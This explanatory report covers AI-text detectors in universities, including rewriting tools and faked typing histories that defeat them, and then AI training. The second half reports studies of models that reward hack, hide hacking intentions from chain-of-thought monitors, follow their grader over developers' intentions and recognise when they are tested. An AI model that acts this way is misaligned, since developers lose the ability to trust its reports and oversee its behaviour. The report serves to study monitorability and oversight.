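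Now suppose that students start using tools that rewrite AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human, and sensitivity falls to 20%. The detector flags 20 AI-written essays and the same 9 honest ones, so 31% of the accused are innocent. Honest students are no more likely to be flagged than before, but each accusation is about three times as likely to be wrong. The university sees only that the number of flags has fallen from 89 to 29.

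The students who still get caught may also be the ones who did the least to hide their cheating. If 75 of the 100 cheaters used a tool that always evaded the detector, and the detector still caught 80% of the other 25, sensitivity would fall to 20%. The university would then punish only cheaters who had not tried to hide what they did.

### How accurate detectors are now

Early AI-text detectors performed poorly. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) evaluated 14 of them, and none recognised all the AI-written documents that a person had edited or a program had paraphrased. All 14 were less than 80% accurate, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of research and university policy.

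The best current detectors do much better on unaltered text. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four AI models write matching ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. On the longest passages, which averaged roughly 800 to 1,000 words, it made no mistakes after the researchers tuned the threshold to their sample.

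A sample of this size can't prove that the false positive rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 1,992. At a university that checked 150,000 honest pieces of work a term, the same detector would wrongly flag about 225. Students may also write differently from the passages tested, which were news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels.

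Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly all the AI text that came from a simple request. When the AI models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and roughly a quarter of the scientific ones.

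Many universities use Turnitin's detector instead, which seems less accurate. Academic Jobs reports that in a study published in February 2026, it classified only 61% of 192 texts correctly and did badly on those that mixed human and AI writing. Universities therefore can't assume that the detector they already have will match Pangram's near-perfect results.

### What rewriting tools do to detection

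Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through one rewriting tool. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. That suggested a good enough detector could still catch AI text after it had been rewritten.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, reported a very different result with another tool. The study used 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. An AI model revised each abstract in two ways and also wrote a new one from the article alone. The detector Pangram missed less than 3% of the new abstracts, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After a commercial rewriting tool altered all the AI versions,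 both detectors missed at least 96% of them.

If every cheater in the earlier example used such a tool, the detector's sensitivity would be about 4%. It would flag 4 guilty students and 9 innocent ones, so most of the accused would be innocent. With a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would still flag 4 guilty students but only about one innocent one. A very low false positive rate therefore protects honest students even when rewriting tools cause the detector to miss almost all cheaters.

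The two studies used different rewriting tools and different kinds of text, so both results may be right. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning. A student whose rewritten essay no longer makes sense may get past the detector but still fail the assignment.

Vendors respond by training their detectors on rewritten text. *DAMAGE* (2025), by researchers at Pangram, studied 19 rewriting and paraphrasing tools. Many detectors missed text rewritten by these tools, but a detector trained to recognise it caught it with few false positives. Turnitin added a similar feature in 2025 and said the tools were shifting students from using AI to "actively concealing it", according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025).

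In August 2025 Pangram reported that it caught 90% of text from the tool that Karr and colleagues later used, its lowest figure for any of 20 tools. Karr and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram, which missed nearly everything. The company has since released Pangram 4, which in the company's own benchmarks catches 98.8% of text from 13 common rewriting tools and wrongly flags one human document in about 24,000, according to The Decoder. The gap between the company's 2025 figure and Karr and colleagues' result is a good reason to wait for outside tests of Pangram 4. Jabarian and Imas expected such an arms race and called for regular audits with published results.

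### Edited by AI or written by AI

The Notre Dame study also found that detectors often flagged abstracts that the AI model had only revised, a problem that better training may not solve. When the model revised an abstract without seeing the article, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older papers and 80% for the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 made little difference. The detectors pick up traces of AI in the wording, which don't show who had the ideas. A student who writes an essay and has a chatbot polish it may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then uses a rewriting tool.

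This comparison probably overstates the risk for students who only correct their grammar, because Karr and colleagues told the model to make each abstract sound better and more human. A flag on such a text is correct if the university bans all AI rewriting, but it implicates an innocent student if the university allows help with wording.

Academics have no consensus on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, according to Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*. Pangram now sorts texts by how much AI contributed, but the company concedes that the boundaries are "more of an art than a science", The Decoder reports. When a detector marked a Berkeley mathematics professor's article on falling standards as partly AI-assisted, the professor replied that AI had only edited it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting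 corners*. The detector's result and the professor's account could both be correct, since editing is a form of assistance.

The original abstracts are also hard to interpret. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of those from 2013 to 2015. Among the recent ones, Pangram flagged 15% overall, 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues point out that long, academic words are associated with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, so the field's usual style can't fully explain the recent flags, and some recent authors probably did use AI.

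### Records of typing and revision

Because a finished essay gives little proof of who wrote it, some teachers ask to see how the student wrote it. A document's history can show, for example, that a thousand words appeared at once just before midnight (The New York Times, quoted by the blogger Jacobs). Turnitin and GPTZero have launched apps that record students' browser activity or writing history so that students can prove the work is theirs, according to NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. A team at Bucknell University is studying how students type, insert, delete and revise (Ferlazzo, 2026, *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*).

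Companies then began to sell programs that imitate typing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that these programs leave a history that looks like a real writing session.

A normal-looking writing history is stronger evidence of honesty when fewer cheaters have one. Suppose 95% of honest students have such a history, and 10% of students who submit AI-written essays do. A normal history is then 9.5 times as common among honest students, which makes it strong evidence in a student's favour. If programs that imitate human writing histories raise the 10% to 80%, a normal history is only 1.2 times as common among honest students and is very weak evidence. Honest students who drafted their essay in another file would still look suspicious.

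Even a genuine record shows only when words entered the document, not who thought of them. In *Student AI use*, Reagle describes requiring students to share their draft histories and document their AI use. Between them, the students used AI for every step, from developing a thesis to writing the prose.

Some companies sell tools for checking students' work as well as tools that students can use to cheat. Grammarly offers teachers a tool that inspects a document's history, and the same app can reword phrases that might set off a detector. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, can also write a complete paper with citations. Constantin quotes Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, as calling the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

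### Honest students who try to look human

AI-text detectors affect people who have done nothing wrong, just as worry about text matching led some students to cite excessively. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reports that British surveys have found that women worry more than men about false accusations. NBC News reports that college students are using AI to avoid being accused of cheating with it. Erin Ramirez, who teaches at California State University, Monterey Bay, told NBC that students were trying to prove "that they're human" even if they had never used AI.

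The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the detector is also making professional authors change how they write. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer says Pangram rated part of an old blog post as 100% AI-written with high confidence, although no AI had written or edited it.

The Notre Dame data show why a rewriting tool might tempt an honest writer. After Karr and colleagues put the recent original abstracts through the tool, Pangram flagged 3% of them instead of 15%, and GPTZero flagged under 2% instead of 9%. But across all the texts in the study, the tool also added length and reduced the variety of the vocabulary. A student who uses it has also let AI rewrite the essay, which may break the rules. And if vendors train their detectors to recognise rewritten text, the detectors could flag honest students who used the tool to protect themselves.

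Defensive rewriting also makes cheating harder to identify, because signs of rewriting are weaker evidence of misconduct if honest students use the same tools as cheaters. Reports of defensive rewriting come from interviews and individual cases, so it is unclear how common it is.

### Why Washington State University dropped its detector

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI-text detector in February 2026 but kept the company's text-matching software. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, by vice provost Davis (2026), explained the decision to instructors. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in autumn 2024. According to Davis, Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1 to 2%, and even 1% would mean almost 1,485 false flags. This assumes that humans wrote all the work. If AI had written a tenth of it, there would be about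 1,340 false flags, which is still a large number of students to suspect wrongly.

Davis also described growing distress and anger among students over false accusations. Between 2023 and 2025, the university's hearing boards found students not responsible in 33% of AI cases, because staff had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. Many instructors had therefore relied on a score that could not support a case by itself. Some of the students found not responsible may still have used AI, so the 33% does not measure how many of the accused were innocent.

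The university's other objection was that only instructors could see the results, so students could not raise a possible problem beforehand. But if students could see their scores, cheaters could revise their essays until the scores fell.

Some staff were unhappy with the decision. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on a faculty forum, says that the change came mid-semester without warning and that staff needed more support, particularly in online courses and writing-heavy programmes. The hearing board now looks for patterns and corroboration across several sources, according to Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors*.

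A university that relies on a score may also lose in court. After Turnitin gave a student's essay a score of 100%, a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused the student of having AI write it. In January 2026 a court refused to dismiss the student's lawsuit and concluded that the university's finding of plagiarism was unfounded, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Davis listed six other American universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that had banned the use of Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases. Yale and Vanderbilt have switched it off, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), and Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) reports that a dozen or more universities have disabled AI detection. But Fresno State has run a pilot with Turnitin's detector on by default, while telling staff that a high score is not proof. Sharkey's *AI Detectors in College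 Classrooms* (2026) finds that colleges are increasingly connecting detectors to their coursework systems.

### The turn to supervised and oral assessment

Universities that give up detectors still need to find out what their students can do. Davis urged instructors to redesign assessments to include secure elements, and recommended the University of Sydney's approach, which separates secure assessments from the rest. Davison reports that in South Africa, where major universities are also switching detectors off, the education specialist Mario Landman recommends oral defences, practical demonstrations and writing in class. In 2025, Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, had already argued for a return to oral teaching and exams, according to *Colleges should go 'medieval' on students to beat AI cheating* (Ma, 2025).

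In November 2026 England's higher education regulator and the sector body Advance HE published research into the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, the research found that "a significant proportion" of assessments were unsupervised and that students could use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little effort. Goldbach now argues that universities should assess how students develop and defend their work.

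The case for supervision is stronger than the case for relying on detectors. Close monitoring reduced copying in exam-room experiments, and in Chirikov's Texas data, grades in courses with many oral presentations did not show the same rise after ChatGPT's release. Asking a student to explain an argument also tests their understanding directly, whoever wrote the essay. However, neither finding comes from a trial of oral exams, so we don't know how much cheating such exams would prevent. Oral exams also take staff time for every student. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, said in The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) that it would be "unfeasible" to move every assessment in person.

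### Whether surveillance moved British students from copying to AI

The Guardian asked 155 UK universities for their proven cases of misconduct over five years, and 131 supplied at least some data. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and early figures suggested a further fall to about 8.5 the following year. Proven cases of AI misconduct rose from 1.6 per 1,000 to 5.1 and were projected to reach about 7.5.

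Up to 2023–24, plagiarism fell by 3.8 cases per 1,000 and AI cases rose by 3.5, as if students had moved from one to the other. But universities had used text-matching software for years before chatbots arrived. The big change was that chatbots made a new essay much easier to get.

Students probably switched from copying websites to using chatbots mostly because a chatbot is faster and answers the question the teacher set. If a university cancelled its text-matching software tomorrow, few students with a free chatbot would go back to copying from websites. Text matching may have encouraged some students to switch sooner, but national totals can't show how many.

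Some of the change may also come from record-keeping. In 2023–24, more than 27% of the universities that responded did not record AI misuse separately. As universities add that category, cases they would once have filed as plagiarism can move into it even if students behave as before. Plagiarism had also risen during the pandemic, when many assessments moved online, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

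Plagiarism and AI cases together came to about 20 per 1,000 in 2023–24 and would fall to 16 on the projected figures. This drop is poor evidence that cheating has declined, because AI use is much harder to prove than copying.

Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written work to their own university's assessments, and 94% of it went undetected, according to The Guardian. The exact figure applies to an earlier generation of AI models and detectors, but more recent numbers also suggest that most AI use goes unrecorded. The projected rate of proven cases is 7.5 per 1,000 students, or less than 1%, while 12% of British undergraduates said in the 2026 survey that they put AI text directly into assessed work, though some of them may have had permission.

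Surveillance is more clearly responsible for the spread of imitation typing and of many rewriting tools. Students would use chatbots even if nobody checked, but they would have no reason to fake a typing history unless a teacher might ask for one. Surveillance has also led to concealment when students use rewriting tools to disguise AI-written essays, though these tools have other uses, such as improving clumsy prose. Karr and colleagues report that one vendor claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many are students or how many are disguising AI-written work.

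## How penalties from a monitor can train an AI model to hide

Unlike a student who fakes a typing history, an AI model can learn to hide misbehaviour without being told that anyone is checking. Developers shape its behaviour with rewards, and hidden misbehaviour may earn more reward than honest work or open misbehaviour.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program called a grader scores each attempt. Training adjusts the model so that attempts with high scores, or rewards, become more likely. If every attempt scores the same, training has no basis for favoring one over another.

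Suppose a model's task is to write code that puts any list of names in alphabetical order, and the grader runs the code on three test lists. One attempt sorts the names properly, while another just contains the right answers for those three lists and fails on any other. Both get full marks, so training makes the model more likely to write either kind of code. The second attempt is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted.

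Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model might state there that it only needs to handle three lists, which makes the job easy for a monitor that reads it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor is now commonly a language model too, and reads another model's actions, its chain of thought or both. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what the monitor can read.

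### Reading a model and penalising it

Developers can use a monitor to alert staff, block dangerous actions or reveal loopholes in the tests without letting its findings affect the reward. Alternatively, they can subtract reward whenever the monitor flags an attempt, and training will then make flagged attempts rarer.

The two uses are harder to keep apart in practice. If a company trains five versions of a model and releases the one its monitor flags least, it has selected for few flags even though the monitor never changed a reward.

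A penalty can make flagged attempts rarer either because the model stops hacking or because it keeps hacking without showing the intention in its chain of thought. Both changes avoid the penalty, and the rewards determine which one training favours.

In an invented example, a model earns 10 points for passing the tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time, and hacking always passes. The monitor takes away 10 points when it flags an attempt. It flags 90% of hacks mentioned in the chain of thought, 10% of unmentioned hacks, and no honest work.

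| Behaviour | Average reward from tests | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Open hacking | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden hacking | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose that at first 60% of attempts are honest, 39% are open hacks and 1% are hidden hacks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its total reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

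| Rounds of training | Honest work | Open hacking | Hidden hacking | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 35% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.3% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 51% | almost 0% | 49% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | almost 0% | 98% | 10% |

After three rounds, the penalty has cut hacking from 40% of attempts to less than 6%, and a developer who stopped there would have a better model. But after 20 rounds, nearly every attempt is a hack, and the monitor flags only 10% of attempts, far fewer than at the start.

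Without the penalty, open and hidden hacking would both earn 10. Hacking would still take over, but 39 of every 40 hacks would remain open, and the monitor would flag about 88% of attempts. The penalty made hidden hacking worth more than open hacking, but the incentive to hack existed without it.

If the monitor flagged more than 40% of hidden hacks, hidden hacking would earn less than honest work and would die out. Better tests would also help. If the tests caught 80% of hacks, hacking would earn only 2 points before any penalty, whether or not the model mentioned it in its chain of thought.

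### Behaviour that never appears cannot earn a reward

The example started with a few hidden hacks. If it had started with none, multiplying by nine would still have given zero. Several reports from November 2026 examine this part of the process.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of an AI model, borrows an equation from population genetics. It applies to a training method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. In each batch, the weight that the model gives to a behaviour changes by

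*κη* × *π* × *Ā*

Here *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is how far their reward is above or below the average, on a standardised scale, and *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 is reinforced ten times as strongly as a behaviour in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1. Rare concealment would grow slowly at first even if it earned a high reward, and more slowly than in the invented example.

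The team fitted the constant on a single run, then used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The team also reports that it could predict how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. If this holds for other models, developers could estimate what a penalty will do before they apply it, provided they can measure the behaviour, which is difficult when a model conceals it.

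*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows that training can even make a useful behaviour fade if it is rare enough. In its experiments, a familiar key usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When models rarely switched, training cut their already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Hiding might disappear in the same way if honest work or open hacking kept earning rewards first.

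This gives some reason for hope, but developers can't count on it. A capable model's reasoning varies over many attempts, and some of it will leave out the plan by accident, for example when a short chain of thought goes straight to the code.

### The OpenAI experiment

At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model, comparable to the company's o3-mini, on coding tasks, and it found two general ways to make tests pass without solving the problem.

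The researchers first used GPT-4o as a monitor only to read the output of a stronger model. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the actions. So a weaker model can oversee a stronger one quite well, at least while the stronger one writes down its plans.

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a small amount of this training, the model became more capable and better behaved, because it spent less effort on hacks and more on real solutions. With too much, it kept hacking at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed its intention to hack. They call this form of concealment "obfuscated reward hacking".

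The researchers could check the hacking separately from the chain of thought, so they did not have to infer concealment from a drop in flags. The result shows that a penalty on reasoning can help at first but can also lead a capable model to conceal its hacking.

The experiment is much less informative about how often this happens. It covered coding tasks, a single kind of model and one main monitor, and a stronger monitor might have kept honest work ahead of hidden cheating for longer. It also doesn't give a general rule for how much pressure is too much. A developer who tracks only the number of flags would see it fall both when the model cheats less and when it hides its cheating.

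Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may need to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept what they call a "monitorability tax". A developer who never penalises bad reasoning also gives up the early improvement that penalties bring. Developers can also reduce hacking by fixing the tests, but nobody can write perfect tests for every task.

### Penalties on the output alone

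Penalties can change a model's chain of thought even when they apply only to what it finally does or says, an approach that seems safer than penalising the reasoning directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect and identifies two ways it happens.

The first mechanism is generalisation. The same network produces both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to produce harmless-looking outputs may start to produce harmless-looking reasoning too.

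Penalties can make a model state its plans less often in its reasoning even if the monitor sees only outputs, because the reasoning comes first and influences the output. Suppose every attempt is a hack, and the monitor flags 60% of the outputs that follow a stated plan to hack and 30% of those that follow reasoning with no such plan. Attempts with a stated plan are then penalized twice as often, so training makes stated plans rarer.

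Drori and colleagues also tested two remedies. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that training on the output can't spill over into the reasoning. The other applies the output's penalty only to the words in the output. These remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Keeping the chain of thought from the monitor is therefore not enough by itself, but developers can reduce the side effect.

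*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the second mechanism more generally. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers gave some actions an unrelated trait. The trait became more common where it tended to accompany high quality and rarer where it accompanied low quality. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread, closely matched these changes. It relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait correlates with success.

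Chains of thought that don't mention hacking could become more common in this way even without a penalty on reasoning. They could also become more common because the model hacks less. Developers have to measure the hacking itself to tell which has happened.

### Models that follow the grader

In the cases described so far, a model can learn concealment without understanding anything about its grader. But a model may also represent what its grader rewards and act on it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

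Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leaders by changing what it believed about them. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy should break the promise more often if the model follows the grader, and the second should do so if the model follows the leaders.

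They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 40% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

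The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make the model break more promises. The model kept its promises when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that the late version's good behaviour depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to reward hack.

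Penalties are harder to interpret when a model seeks reward. A penalty may teach the model that a particular grader penalises a particular behaviour, without changing the rest of its conduct. The model would then look better wherever it expected that grader. Some models also recognise experiments that study this as tests, which makes their behaviour harder to measure.

A reward-seeking model may reason openly about its grader, as many of the o3 versions' chains of thought did. But in the researchers' targeted tests, 39 to 42% of attempts ended in an action aimed at the grader, while only 30 to 32% contained explicit reasoning about it. A monitor that looked for such reasoning would have missed some of those actions, even though nobody had trained the model to leave that reasoning out.

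The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so the result does not refute the earlier one. It does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes any model follow its grader.

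Differences in how varied their training was may be one reason o3 and Olmo 3 differed, though nobody has yet shown this. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking has an advantage when training covers many kinds of task, because working out what the grader wants can help on all of them, while a trick that works on one task is useless on the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several training setups, and they say such measurements offer a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

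### Whether monitors can still read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, listed the effect of training pressure among the questions researchers had to answer before trusting this kind of monitoring. It also raised the question of whether a model would become harder to monitor simply because it knew that someone was reading its chain of thought.

The first measurements were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both. However, the researchers tested ordinary reasoning and warned that their method can't replace tests with models that deliberately evade a monitor. An explanation could be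 clear and look complete but still leave out the model's real reason.

In December 2025 Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested more directly whether a monitor could detect particular behaviour. In one type of test, the researchers changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the chain of thought that it had affected the answer. They scored monitors by

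sensitivity × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it also flags every innocent case.

Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Longer chains of thought generally helped, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability. The tests could also detect simple models that the researchers had trained to conceal their reasoning, which makes the good results for ordinary models more convincing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's later release of most of the tests and the scoring code for others to use.

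This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' finding. Their model learned to hide when training put strong pressure on the chain of thought itself, whereas *Monitoring Monitorability* mostly examined models trained in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning can leave the chain of thought readable if the reward does not penalize what it reveals.

METR, an outside evaluation group, also found that reading a model's reasoning helped monitors. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors tried to catch models secretly carrying out a side task. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the detection rate by over 50 percentage points. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without them, so there was less room to improve. More capable models were better monitors and also better at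 completing side tasks unnoticed, so greater capability does not clearly favour either monitors or the models they watch.

OpenAI has likewise described its models' reasoning as generally easy to understand and monitor, but warned that this could change if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring them.

OpenAI's more recent findings are less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. A model that does both well has less need to write out a plan and can better disguise any plan it does write.

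Models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning (those with lower perplexity) were also better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

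The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in the models it tests before release. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned about the problem in May 2026.

Much of this decline may have nothing to do with penalties. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read, even if it was never penalised for its reasoning. Similarly, chatbots made cheating harder to prove without any new surveillance. To find out how much a penalty contributes, researchers need to train otherwise identical models with and without it, then measure misbehaviour by some means other than the monitor used in the reward.

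### What developers disclose about their own training

Developers can also put training pressure on a model's chain of thought by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training, and a miscommunication had exposed chains of thought in Opus 4.

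Exposure means the system giving the reward could see the reasoning. It does not show that the system penalised signs of misbehaviour, or that the models learned to hide anything. An 8% exposure may have had little effect if the visible reasoning rarely changed the score. But the most recent error went unnoticed for a long time, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error to prevent a repeat. Without a process that prevents such errors, a company could believe it was only reading the chain of thought while its training also rewarded reasoning that looked good.

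*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models. The first layer is a set of probes that check a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, for signs of trouble. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come next, and people respond to what these layers find. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of its internal traffic.

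Probes could help where a chain of thought leaves something out, because they do not rely on what the model writes. But if a developer subtracted reward whenever a probe fired, training would favour any change that kept the probe from firing, including changes that left the misbehaviour intact. OpenAI treats monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate problem from detecting misbehaviour.

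## When AI models recognise that they are being tested

Tests that developers run before releasing a model can mislead them even if no monitor ever affected the model's training. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, by reading its reasoning for mentions of a test, or by changing whether it believes it is being tested and checking whether its behaviour changes.

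### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model the record of a conversation or coding session and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 records from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest score as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for sessions in which a model worked as an agent.

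The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Suppose a model rates three tests at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations at 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher rating in five of the six possible test-conversation pairs, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

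Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may itself raise the rating it gives. If the question raised all five ratings by 0.1, the score would stay the same, because it depends only on their order. But if the question mainly raised the ratings of ambiguous real conversations, the score would change.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer set of 746 records, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. However, the scores depend on the method, because questions that bring out one model's ability can work badly on another. Every model also rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions by other models, so the choice of real sessions can change which model seems most aware.

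This method measures what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it would think by itself that it might be being tested. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, but that holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Reading the reasoning

A monitor can instead count how often a model brings up a test in its chain of thought without prompting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for the capability-focused part of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

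Awareness of being tested also rose in other developers' models. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

The main weakness of this method is that it misses awareness the model does not write down. Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and writes this down in a third of those cases, so a monitor finds a mention in 20% of test runs. If the next version recognises 80% of its tests but writes this down in only an eighth of those cases, mentions fall to 10% even though awareness has risen.

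Real counts can be just as ambiguous. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar case in a test that tempts o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and the model's release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

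Models may also write less when they know they are being monitored. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

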